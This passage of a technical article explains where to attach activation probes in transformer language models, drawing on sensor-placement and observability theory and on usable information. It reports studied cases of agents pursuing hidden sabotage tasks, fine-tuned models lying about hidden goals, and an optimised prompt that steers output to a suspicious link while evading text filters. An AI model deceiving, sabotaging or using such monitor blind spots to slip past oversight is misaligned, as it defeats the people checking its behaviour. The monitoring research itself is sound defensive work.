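# Where to Place Activation Monitors in a Neural Network: A Sensor Placement Approach

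## What an activation monitor reads and why its position matters

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a neural network's activations, the vectors the network computes between input and output, while it runs, and raises an alarm when they indicate something unsafe. Most of the networks monitored this way are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Ordinary safety filters read the user's text or the model's response instead. Reading activations adds little computation because the model has to compute them anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the monitors that Google DeepMind runs on Gemini, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

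A large model produces many activations for every word, so anyone building a monitor has to choose which ones to read. They have to pick a layer and decide whether to read before or after the attention module, and at the last word of the prompt or at every word. Control engineers call a version of this problem sensor placement, and they have worked on it for thermometers in buildings and instruments in power grids. Some of their methods carry over to neural networks, but it is less clear how much they help there.

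### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector called its embedding. This vector has a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It then passes through a stack of layers with the same design but different weights. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. This whole computation, from tokens to scores, is called a forward pass.

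Each layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention module moves information between positions in the text. It has several heads working in parallel, and each computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, then brings in a weighted mix of information from them. The vector for "it" can therefore come to hold information about a noun ten words back. The MLP handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, credits MLPs with transforming features and retrieving facts.

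Neither module replaces the vector it receives. Each one adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream, and the name has stuck. For one token at layer $l$:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream entering the layer, $a_l$ is the attention output and $m_l$ is the MLP output. The MLP comes after attention, so its input is $h_l + a_l$. In most current models, both modules receive a rescaled copy of the stream, but their outputs are added to the original. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures a layer's contribution by subtracting the stream before the layer from the stream after it, which leaves $a_l + m_l$. Applying the same equation from the first layer upward shows that the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs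 of all earlier modules.

The sum is complete at the last layer, but a monitor there can miss information that was added to the stream and then cancelled. Suppose one entry of the stream stands for "this request is harmful" and starts at 0. An attention head adds 2.0 to it, and the MLP in the same layer adds −1.8. A monitor on the attention output would read 2.0, while a monitor on the stream after the layer would read 0.2. Elhage and colleagues note that information persists in the stream unless a later module deletes it, and they saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this by adding the negative of what is already there. The stream also has limited space. In a 50-layer model, by their count, the neurons in the first 25 layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. Reading early is also risky, because the layers that work out whether a request is harmful may not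 have run yet.

### Where a monitor can attach

The equation more or less supplies the list of places. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) separates the stream before attention from the stream between attention and MLP, and the two module outputs complete the set:

- the residual stream as it enters the layer, $h_l$;
- the attention output $a_l$, or the output of a single head;
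- the residual stream between the modules, $h_l + a_l$;
- the MLP output $m_l$, or the neurons inside the MLP.

All of these exist separately at every token, so a reading site is a combination of layer, module and token position. With four sites per layer, a 36-layer model has 144 sites per token, not counting individual attention heads. Monitors also use token positions differently. Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe averages its score over the whole prompt, whereas Cunningham and colleagues score every token as the model generates it, so that they can stop a bad answer partway through.

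### From an activation to an alarm

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space. The probe measures how far the activation $h$ extends along that direction, so changes to $h$ perpendicular to it don't affect the score.

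To train a probe, a researcher collects examples labelled 1 for unsafe and 0 for harmless, runs the model on each and saves the activation at the chosen site. An optimiser then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$ for an unsafe example and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one. This loss is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The language model's weights do not change. A probe for an easy target, such as harmful intent, does not need much data. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), which covered 12 models, found that 100 examples per class were enough to fit a direction for harmful intent.

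Suppose an activation has only three entries, $h = (2.0, -1.0, 0.5)$, and the monitor has weights $w = (0.8, -0.5, 1.2)$ and constant $b = -1.5$. The weighted sum is $1.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.7$. Adding the constant gives 1.2, so the score is $\sigma(1.2)$, or about 0.77. If the operator has set the alarm threshold at 0.7, the monitor raises an alarm. Another prompt produces $h = (0.4, 0.2, 0.5)$. The weighted sum plus the constant is then −0.68 and the score is about 0.34, so the monitor doesn't raise an alarm.

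The threshold is a separate decision from the probe. Suppose four unsafe prompts score 0.92, 0.77, 0.60 and 0.35, and five harmless ones score 0.72, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.7, the monitor flags two of the four unsafe prompts, a recall of 50%, and one of the five harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches all four unsafe prompts but doubles the false positive rate to 40%. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials, explains that sliding the threshold across its whole range traces out the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows every available tradeoff between recall and false positive rate.

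AUROC, the area under that curve, summarises it in one number. It equals the chance that a random unsafe case scores above a random harmless one. The nine prompts above make 20 such pairs, and the unsafe prompt scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which uses probes to find faulty tool calls, favours AUROC for comparing models because it does not depend on how common the errors are.

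How common harmful requests are matters a great deal for a deployed monitor. If a service handles a million harmless requests a day, a false positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms a day. That service can only use the far left end of the ROC curve, where false positive rates are low, but AUROC averages over the whole curve. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that combined activations with observable signals and had an AUROC of 0.957. At a threshold set for 5% false positives, it caught only 64% of the unsafe cases, short of the paper's target of 80%.

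Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, found a similar mismatch when they compared probes with monitors that read an agent's actions as text. The two kinds had fairly close AUROCs, but at a 1% false positive rate on the largest Qwen3.5 model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. Someone who ranks reading sites by AUROC alone could choose the wrong one.

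### What counts as unsafe

"Unsafe internal state" is shorthand, because people label prompts, statements or actions rather than internal states. Training finds whatever in the activations correlates with those labels. The labelled property is the monitor's target, and targets differ considerably between monitors.

Kramár and colleagues look for requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to classify because they closely resemble requests from people defending their own systems. Cunningham and colleagues look for harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their labels each cover a whole conversation, but the probe must score every token, including those that come before anything harmful.

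Hollinsworth and colleagues train probes on knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. They chose this category over "deception" to avoid establishing intent. Belief is also hard to establish, and they accept three kinds of evidence for it: the conversation clearly contains the fact, the model gives the other answer once the pressure to lie is gone, or its training is known to have instilled the belief. They then use the same probes to detect sabotage, in tests where an agent has an ordinary task and a hidden one that the user never requested. A language-model judge marks the first step that serves the hidden task, and that step and all later ones count as unsafe.

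One experiment is a good argument for reading activations. Two fine-tuned models both deny having the same hidden goal, but only one is lying. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts have the same structure, so a text filter has no basis for telling the denials apart. The activation probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

Where the evidence can appear also depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. A harmful request is complete once the model has processed the prompt, but sabotage may begin forty steps into a task.

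### How much position matters

*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) fitted one linear probe to each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to detect harmful behaviour in records of agents at work. It scored the probes by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the two classes. The score rose through the early layers, peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 and fell to 79.0 at the last layer. Reading too early would have lowered the score more than reading at the last layer. The 1.9-point gap between layer 22 and the last layer is modest, and it is probably slightly overstated because layer 22 was the best of 36 on one validation set.

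The choice of module can matter more than that. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that, for harmful requests about chemistry, probes on attention and MLP activations beat probes on the residual stream by 7% to 12% on a logarithmic variant of AUROC, across three models. Most earlier work had used the residual stream.

The best layer can also depend on the behaviour and the data. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found this in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, where they ran the same pipeline on a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes.

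Existing monitors differ in which layers they read. Kramár and colleagues read one layer from the middle of the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers, spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, and Cunningham and colleagues read every layer by default. These choices could all be right, since the models and targets differ, but that is unlikely.

### The placement problem

Every sensor placement problem has a quantity to infer, many candidate positions and a limit on how many can be used. Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, worked with temperature readings from 54 positions in an Intel laboratory in Berkeley and asked which few positions would allow the best estimate of the temperature everywhere else. Ranieri, Chebira and Vetterli (2013), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placement for Linear Inverse Problems*, attribute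 the limit to physical or economic constraints. When sensors differ in price, the limit becomes a budget, and *Multifidelity sensor placement in Bayesian state estimation problems* (2026) treats the choice as a variant of the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to fill a bag of fixed capacity with the most valuable items.

In a neural network the candidates are reading sites and the quantity to infer is the target. Write $V$ for the set of all candidate sites and $S$ for the chosen ones. The problem is then

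$$\max_{S \subseteq V} F(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{cost}(S) \le \text{budget}$$

where $F(S)$ is the detection performance of the best monitor that someone can train on the activations from $S$. Recall at a 1% false positive rate, measured on new examples, would be a sensible choice of $F$. If every site costs the same, the budget is just a number of sites. A linear probe extends to several sites without trouble, by joining their activations end to end into one long vector and giving every entry its own weight.

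The analogy is imperfect because a developer with access to the model can record every activation, whereas a building's temperature is measured only where someone has installed a thermometer. The budget therefore reflects a choice about how much computing, storage and training data to use, more than a physical limit.

When only a small set of sites is wanted, $F$ has to score the set as a whole, because testing each site alone and keeping the top few can select sites that provide nearly the same information. Each layer adds to a running sum, so the vectors at layers 22 and 23 differ only by what one layer added. If layer 22 scores best, layer 23 probably scores nearly as well and contributes little that is new. A site elsewhere with a lower score might catch cases that both of them miss.

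There are too many possible sets of sites to try them all. *Data-Driven Sparse Sensor Placement for Reconstruction* (Manohar, Brunton and colleagues, 2017) gives the number of ways to place $p$ sensors among $n$ positions as $n!/((n-p)!\,p!)$. Choosing four sites out of 144 allows more than 17 million placements, and each would need its own trained probe. A practical method needs a quantity that predicts $F$ and is easier to compute. One candidate comes from observability, the part of control theory that studies whether measurements are enough to work out a system's hidden state.

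## Writing the network as a system with sensors

Control engineers describe a system they can only partly see with two equations, one for how its state changes from step to step and one for what the sensors read:

$$x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), \qquad y(k) = C\,x(k)$$

The state $x(k)$ is a list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines everything the system will do. For a heated building, it would hold the temperature of every room and wall. The input $u(k)$ comes from outside, like the heat from a boiler, and $y(k)$ contains the sensor readings. Each row of the matrix $C$ is one sensor, so placing sensors means choosing the rows of $C$. A thermometer in the third room is a row with a 1 in third place and zeros elsewhere. A linear probe is also a sensor of this kind, with its weights $w$ as the row.

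### Depth or token position

For a neural network, $k$ can index the layers, as it does in *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026). The network's input is the initial state, and each layer computes the next state. No other input enters between layers, so $u$ drops out. The residual stream equation, $h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$, already has this form.

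The paper's experiments use small image classifiers. In a transformer, the attention output at one token depends on the activations at earlier tokens, so one token's residual stream is not enough to compute the next layer. The state has to include the activations at every position, which is about four million numbers for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a residual stream with 4,096 entries. Each layer also has its own weights, so $f$ changes at every step.

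The other option is to treat each token as a step. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes both options. In the token version, the state is the whole text so far, which grows by one token at each step. That token comes either from outside or from the model itself. Textbook control theory, however, assumes a state of fixed size.

The Mamba2 language model design fits the token reading better because it replaces attention with a fixed-size memory and updates that memory at every token. *GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) uses control theory to find which parts of the memory the model can do without. The model's matrices depend on the text, so the standard formulas do not apply, and *GHOST* instead estimates the quantities they would give from data. Deleting half of the memory raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model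 predicts text, by about one point. The main test model scored 13.17 with its full memory.

The task is to choose which layers to monitor, so $k$ denotes depth unless the text says otherwise. For a monitor that follows a long conversation, $k$ can instead count tokens, and the monitor can use state observers such as the Kalman filter.

### When the readings determine the state

A system is observable if its inputs and outputs over some finite time are enough to work out its initial state. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (Chahine, Rus and colleagues, 2025) uses this standard definition. *Learning Hybrid Dynamics Models With Simulator-Informed Latent States* (2023) points out that an observable state in control theory is hidden and an engineer has to infer it, whereas machine learning researchers tend to use the word for things they can measure directly.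 *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses it in a third sense, for a probe signal that remains after controlling for the model's confidence in its output.

For a linear system with no input, $x(k+1) = A\,x(k)$, there is a simple test. The first reading is $Cx(0)$, the next is $CAx(0)$, the one after that is $CA^2x(0)$, and so on. Stacking the matrices gives

$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{bmatrix}$$

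where $n$ is the number of state variables. All the readings together equal $\mathcal{O}\,x(0)$. Exactly one starting state fits them if $\mathcal{O}$ has rank $n$, meaning that it has $n$ independent rows. Rows beyond $CA^{n-1}$ are always combinations of earlier ones, so there is no point in adding them. Known inputs don't change the test either, because the engineer can calculate their effect and subtract it.

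If the rank is lower than $n$, some directions of the state produce readings of zero at every step. These directions form the unobservable subspace. Two states that differ only along one of them produce identical readings at every step.

The rank test gives a yes or a no, and it ignores how strong the readings are. The observability Gramian measures that:

$$Q = \sum_{k} (A^\top)^k C^\top C A^k$$

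For a starting state $x_0$, $x_0^\top Q\, x_0$ is the sum of the squared readings that state produces. Each eigenvector of $Q$ is a direction in state space, and its eigenvalue is the total squared reading from a state of length 1 in that direction. A direction is unobservable if its eigenvalue is zero, and the sensors register it only very faintly if its eigenvalue is tiny. Chahine and colleagues sum over infinitely many steps, which works for stable systems. A network has a fixed number of layers, so a finite sum is the natural choice.

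### Two variables and one sensor

Take a system with two state variables and a sensor on the first:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & c \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

At each step, $x_1$ gains $c$ times $x_2$, and $x_2$ stays as it is. In a network, $x_1$ could be the direction that a probe reads and $x_2$ a feature that the next layer copies into that direction with strength $c$. Two readings give

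$$y(0) = x_1, \qquad y(1) = x_1 + c\,x_2$$

so $x_2 = (y(1) - y(0))/c$, as long as $c$ is not zero. The matrices for these two steps are

$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & c \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & c \\ c & c^2 \end{bmatrix}$$

If each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two readings has an error of about 0.07. Dividing by $c$ magnifies that error.

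| $c$ | Rank of $\mathcal{O}$ | Smallest eigenvalue of $Q$ | Typical error in $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.117 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.00005 | 7.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no estimate possible |

If $x_2$ is 1 for unsafe prompts and 0 for harmless ones, the sensor separates them easily when $c$ is 0.5. When $c$ is 0.01, the system still passes the rank test, but the error is seven times the difference between unsafe and harmless prompts, so the sensor can't detect $x_2$ in practice. When $c$ is 0, the sensor can't detect $x_2$ even in theory.

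Placing a sensor on $x_2$ itself fixes both bad cases. Adding the row $[0, 1]$ to $C$ raises the smallest eigenvalue at $c = 0.01$ from 0.00005 to 1.99. Waiting also helps when $c$ is small, because the copies accumulate in $x_1$. After 35 steps the reading has moved by $0.35\,x_2$, which is enough to detect. Waiting works only if nothing else writes to $x_1$ in the meantime, which is unlikely in a real residual stream.

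### When only one quantity matters

A monitor doesn't need four million numbers. It needs one. Control theory has a version of observability for this case: let $z = Gx$ be the quantity of interest, where $G$ is a matrix with as few as one row. Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, give the condition under which the readings determine $z$:

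$$\text{rank}\begin{bmatrix} \mathcal{O} \\ G \end{bmatrix} = \text{rank}(\mathcal{O})$$

Adding $G$ to the stack must not raise the rank, which means that $z$ must be a linear combination of quantities that can already be recovered from the sensor readings. In the two-variable system with $c = 0$, the target $G = [1, 0]$ meets this condition. The targets $G = [0, 1]$ and $G = [1, 1]$ fail because both include the second variable, which can't be recovered.

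Montanari and colleagues illustrate this with a network of ten variables and two sensors. The rank of $\mathcal{O}$ is 9, so the sensors can't determine the full state, but they can still determine the one variable of interest. Estimating it requires tracking only two variables. Montanari and colleagues used the same approach to detect cyberattacks on power grids from limited measurements and to estimate infections in areas with little testing.

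The rank test also has a version that needs only a diagram of which variables influence which. Roughly, each target needs a chain of influence leading from it to some sensor. If the diagram meets this condition, almost every choice of connection strengths passes the rank test. This version is useful for large networks whose exact connection strengths are unknown, but like the rank test, it counts a connection of strength 0.01 as much as one of 0.5.

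### Recovering a language model's state from its text

In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) asked whether someone who sees only a model's output can work out its state. They count time in tokens and define the state as the most recent tokens, up to the model's context length. The "feelings" in the title are half-jokingly defined as internal states that never show in the output.

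The first theorem covers models in which fixed rules turn the text into an output and the output into the next token. After the model has produced $t$ tokens, an observer can reconstruct the last $t$ entries of the window, because every token the model produces becomes the newest entry. Once $t$ reaches the context length, the observer can reconstruct the whole window. An observer who also knows the prompt knows the whole state at all times.

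This result is modest. The observer recovers only the text, which was already visible, and the proof uses nothing specific to transformers. Computing the activations from the text also requires the weights. Without the prompt, the observer has to wait until the original text has dropped out of the context window, and few conversations with a modern model would last that long.

The second theorem concerns models that feed a vector back into themselves instead of a token. Liu and colleagues prove that such a model can have states that no amount of output will reveal, by constructing one whose output stays constant for every starting state. This proves that such models are possible, but it doesn't show that any particular model behaves this way.

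Experiments also show that different hidden system prompts, the instructions a provider places before the user's message, can lead to identical text. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B with 100 different one-token system prompts, always taking the most likely next token. For GPT-2, the largest group with identical text contained about 35% of the system prompts, even after 100 tokens of output. For LLaMA-2-7B, it contained about 20%. Optimising the user's prompt to expose the differences shrank the largest group to 1% on GPT-2, but still left more than one candidate.

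A single stray token often has little effect on what a model writes, so the high percentages are not very surprising. In an experiment more relevant to monitoring, Liu and colleagues optimised a system prompt, this time a vector instead of a real token, so that LLaMA-2-7B would at first write the same text as it did with a harmless prompt. When asked whether large language models are dangerous, the model gave the same opening sentence with both prompts, but with the optimised one, its next sentence sent the reader to a suspicious link. Finding such a prompt took less than ten minutes on old graphics cards. A text filter cannot tell the two cases apart until the outputs diverge, whereas the activations are computed from different inputs from the start. They did not test whether a probe could have detected the difference.

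### The operator already has the state

Unlike Liu and colleagues' observer, a company that runs its own model has the weights, the system prompt and every token. It can compute every activation exactly with one forward pass, so the system is observable before anyone places a sensor.

The formal tests therefore don't help decide where to put a monitor, because every layer passes them. If a monitor reads the residual stream at every position of one layer, $C$ is the identity matrix for that layer, so the rank is full and every possible $G$ passes the functional test. This is equally true of layer 2 and layer 30.

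A heating engineer knows which entry of the state holds the temperature, but may have no way to measure it there. Someone building a monitor can measure all four million numbers in the state, but doesn't know which combination of them means that the model is knowingly stating a falsehood. They have to estimate $G$ from labelled examples, and there may be no linear $G$ that works.

Faint signals are also hard to detect in a neural network, though the noise has a different source. The activations are exact apart from rounding, but they vary with the topic, the language, the formatting and everything else the model represents. This variation can hide a feature from a probe if the feature has only a small effect on the activations, just as noise hid $x_2$ when $c$ was 0.01.

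A few researchers have computed Gramians for neural networks, and these might be used to place monitors. Hamadouche and Hussain measure how strongly each direction of a layer affects the network's final scores, using the derivatives of those scores with respect to the activations. They also measure how much the data vary along each direction, and keep only directions that rank high on both measures. The method evidently finds directions that the network can do without. In a network that classifies small photographs, it cut the number of hidden units from 4,608 to 1,339, and accuracy fell from 54.45% to 54.44%. On handwritten digits, a cut from 1,024 units to 277 lowered accuracy from 96.60% to 95.45%.

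This kind of Gramian is a poor guide for placing a monitor, though, because it gives a high value to directions that change the network's next output. A concealed unsafe state might have almost no effect on the next word, and would then get a low value. A probe can read that state directly if it is attached where the state is strong.

*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) shows how much the setup matters. Moon stacks the activations of all hidden layers into one state and approximates the network around a single input by a linear map. He treats this map as static, with $A = 0$, so the sum for the Gramian reduces to $C^\top C$. Only the last hidden layer feeds directly into the output, so all neurons in earlier layers get an observability of zero, even though they affect the output through later layers. Moon's examples are toy networks, one with four hidden neurons, and he presents the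 work as a control engineer's starting point for others to extend.

### Reconstruction and detection

Most of the sensor placement literature aims at reconstruction. Manohar and colleagues, for example, choose sensors to rebuild the full signal from a few measurements. Detection only requires telling two groups apart, and the best sensors for it can be completely different from the best ones for reconstruction.

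Suppose an activation has two entries and a monitor can read only one. The first entry has a standard deviation of 10 and the same distribution for harmful and harmless prompts. The second is about 1 for harmful prompts and about 0 for harmless ones, give or take 0.1. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the first entry captures 99.7% of the total variance, so it is the better choice for reconstructing the activation. But as a detector it has an AUROC of 0.5. The second entry is nearly useless for reconstruction but separates the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly.

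Detection also tends to need fewer sensors. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Sensor Placement and Enhanced Sparsity for Classification*, looked for the pixels that best distinguish photographs of cats from those of dogs, using 121 pictures of each animal with 4,096 pixels per picture. They first summarised the pictures with a small number of patterns and found the combination that best separated the two animals. Then they searched for the smallest set of pixels that reproduced this combination.

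Accuracy levelled off at around 80% with about 15 pixels, nearly as good as using patterns computed from the whole image. By their account, reconstructing a natural image usually takes between a tenth and a third as many measurements as it has pixels, or at least 400 here. The chosen pixels clustered around the eyes, mouth, forehead and tops of the ears, where cats and dogs differ. Randomly chosen pixels did worse, but the gap narrowed as more were used, so careful placement mattered most when there were few sensors.

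An accuracy of 80% would be far too low for a safety monitor. The misclassified pictures included dogs with pointed ears, which a linear classifier could not separate from the cats. Choosing better pixels doesn't solve that problem, but a transformer might, because its later layers can rearrange the information before the monitor reads it.

### Why a later layer can be better without knowing more

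Information theory seems to rule this out. The mutual information $I(X; z)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $z$, for an observer with unlimited computing power. Let $X_l$ be the activations at all positions of layer $l$ and $z$ the label. The next layer is a fixed function of this one, and the data processing inequality states that applying a function to data cannot add information:

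$$I(X_{l+1}; z) \le I(X_l; z)$$

The bound holds at every layer, so no later layer can contain more information about the label than the embeddings, which only re-encode the text. The probes on Qwen3-4B did best at layer 22 of 36, even though the best place for a monitor by this measure is at the embeddings.

The inequality requires the function to be the same in every case. This is true for one deployed model, but not for the experiment with two fine-tuned models that both deny having a hidden goal, because the liar and the honest model differ in their weights. Each layer applies different weights in the two models, so later activations can reveal which model produced them even if the text does not.

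It also applies only to all positions taken together. A monitor that reads a single position can get more information at deeper layers. At the start of the network, the vector for the last token holds only that token, which may be a question mark. Attention then adds information from the rest of the prompt.

In principle, the final vector at the last token retains all the information in the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for randomly initialised weights and a finite number of ordinary training steps, the probability that two different prompts lead to the same vector is zero. The researchers also compared 100,000 prompts in pairs, about five billion comparisons per model, and found no collision at any layer. Given the activations at every position of one layer, their algorithm recovered the exact text of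 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds each on average.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes, however, that a transformer's modules lose information when given arbitrary vectors. The model is reversible only for sequences of tokens, which are the inputs it can actually receive and the ones that matter for monitoring.

So for any label that depends on the prompt, the final vector at the last token in theory contains as much information about the label as the whole text does. Mutual information is therefore the same across layers, which makes it no more useful for placing a monitor than the rank test was.

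The distances between vectors are more informative. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart at layer 1, 0.129 in the middle of the model and 0.620 at the last layer. Part of this increase may come from vectors getting longer with depth. Still, early in the model the last token's vector resembles the system with $c = 0.01$. It passes the formal test, but the differences are so small that a practical detector would struggle to use them. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. That is fair, but it is little help to someone who has to run the probe.

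### Usable information

What a monitor needs is a measure that takes the limits of the probe into account. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide one. They start by fixing a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about $z$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach:

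$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](z)\right]$$

Here $f[X](z)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. For linear probes, this is the cross-entropy loss that a developer already minimises in training. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(z)$ is the same quantity for predictors that get no activations and have to guess from the base rate. The difference is the usable information:

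$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid X)$$

If half of the prompts are unsafe, guessing 0.5 every time gives a loss of 0.69. Suppose the best linear probe reaches a loss of 0.60 at layer 5 and 0.25 at layer 22. The usable information is then 0.09 at layer 5 and 0.44 at layer 22. The measure can't go below zero, because a probe with zero weights does as well as guessing.

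Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow when a network processes its input. Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages as an example. The ciphertext determines the message, so an observer with unlimited computing power learns as much from the ciphertext as from the decrypted text. An observer with limited computing power learns almost nothing from the ciphertext but a lot from the decrypted text.

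A layer of a network can do something similar on a small scale. Let an activation have two entries, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are each independently 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the prompt be unsafe when exactly one of them is 1. The two entries determine the label, but no line separates $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ from $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The best linear probe therefore always outputs 0.5, and its usable information is zero. If the next MLP computes $|x_1 - x_2|$ and adds it to the stream as a third entry, that entry equals the label. The mutual information stays the same, but the usable information rises from zero to its maximum.

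This resolves the conflict with the layer 22 result. For a given model, the text may fully determine a label such as "the model believes this statement is false", but to find that label, a probe on the embeddings would have to repeat much of the computation the model has done by its middle layers.

Usable information depends on the choice of predictor family $\mathcal{V}$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, and later layers lose any advantage over earlier ones. Similarly, a probe as large as the remaining layers could in principle compute them itself, so it would lose nothing by reading an early layer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a highly nonlinear encoding holds plenty of information but a restricted predictor can use little of it. A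 ranking of layers therefore holds for one kind of probe and is likely to change if a developer switches from linear probes to small neural networks.

Usable information is also much easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of entries. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so quadrupling the data halves the bound. The bound is looser for more flexible families of probes, which is one reason to keep probes simple.

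The measure averages the loss over all examples, so, like AUROC, it can favour a site that is good overall over one that catches more positives at a false positive rate of 1%. But unlike the rank test and mutual information, it gives different values to different layers. It also extends to several sites at once if $X$ is their joined activations. Calculating it requires labelled examples and a trained probe at every site being compared, because the weights alone are not enough.

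## Measuring how readable the target is at each layer

To compare layers, researchers train a probe at each one, which they call a layer sweep. Most sweeps use one site per layer, usually the residual stream after the layer, and produce a curve of probe performance against depth. A careful sweep has six steps:

1. Divide the labelled examples into three parts: one for training probes, one for choosing the layer and one for the final score.
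2. Run the model once on each example and save the activations from every layer.
3. Train one probe per layer, using the same method everywhere.
4. Score every probe on the second part and pick a layer.
5. Repeat the training and the choice with different random splits and seeds, to see whether the same layer keeps winning.
6. Score the chosen probe on the third part, and then on examples of a different kind from those it was trained on.

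Sweeping across layers takes little compute, because one forward pass computes every layer. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra et al., 2026) trained probes on seven models with up to 7 billion parameters to detect wrong answers to trivia questions. The whole study, including attempts to correct the answers, took about 0.9 GPU-hours. Storage is rarely a problem either, as long as the developer keeps only one vector per layer for each prompt. For 10,000 prompts and a model with 36 layers and 2,560 entries per vector, the files take up about 1.8 gigabytes at two bytes per entry.

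### Making the comparison between layers fair

Closely related examples have to stay on the same side of every split. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) probed 16 models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. It kept all examples with the same word together, because a probe trained on examples with "cat" could get test examples with "cat" right by recognising the word. A safety dataset with twenty rewordings of one harmful request has the same problem.

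Vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer with depth, so the usual penalty on large probe weights restricts some layers more than others. Rescaling every entry to mean 0 and variance 1 removes most of this effect. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) does this for a probe that predicts from the last token of the prompt whether Qwen3-4B will write correct code. Di Cicco computes the means and variances on the training examples only and also tunes the penalty strength.

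The sweep should use the kind of probe the developer plans to deploy, because the ranking of layers can change with the probe. Bajwa and Poesio swept Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a difference-of-means probe, which needs no training because its direction is the average activation for one class minus the average for the other. They then put logistic regression probes at the layers that scored best, and they acknowledge that this gives the difference-of-means probe a mild advantage.

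### Why the winning layer looks better than it is

It's tempting to skip the second part of the data, score every layer on the test set and report the highest number. That number is biased upward. Let $F(l)$ be the true performance at layer $l$ and $\varepsilon_l$ the error from having a finite test set, with an average of zero. The measured score is $F(l) + \varepsilon_l$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_l \big(F(l) + \varepsilon_l\big)\right] \ge \max_l F(l)$$

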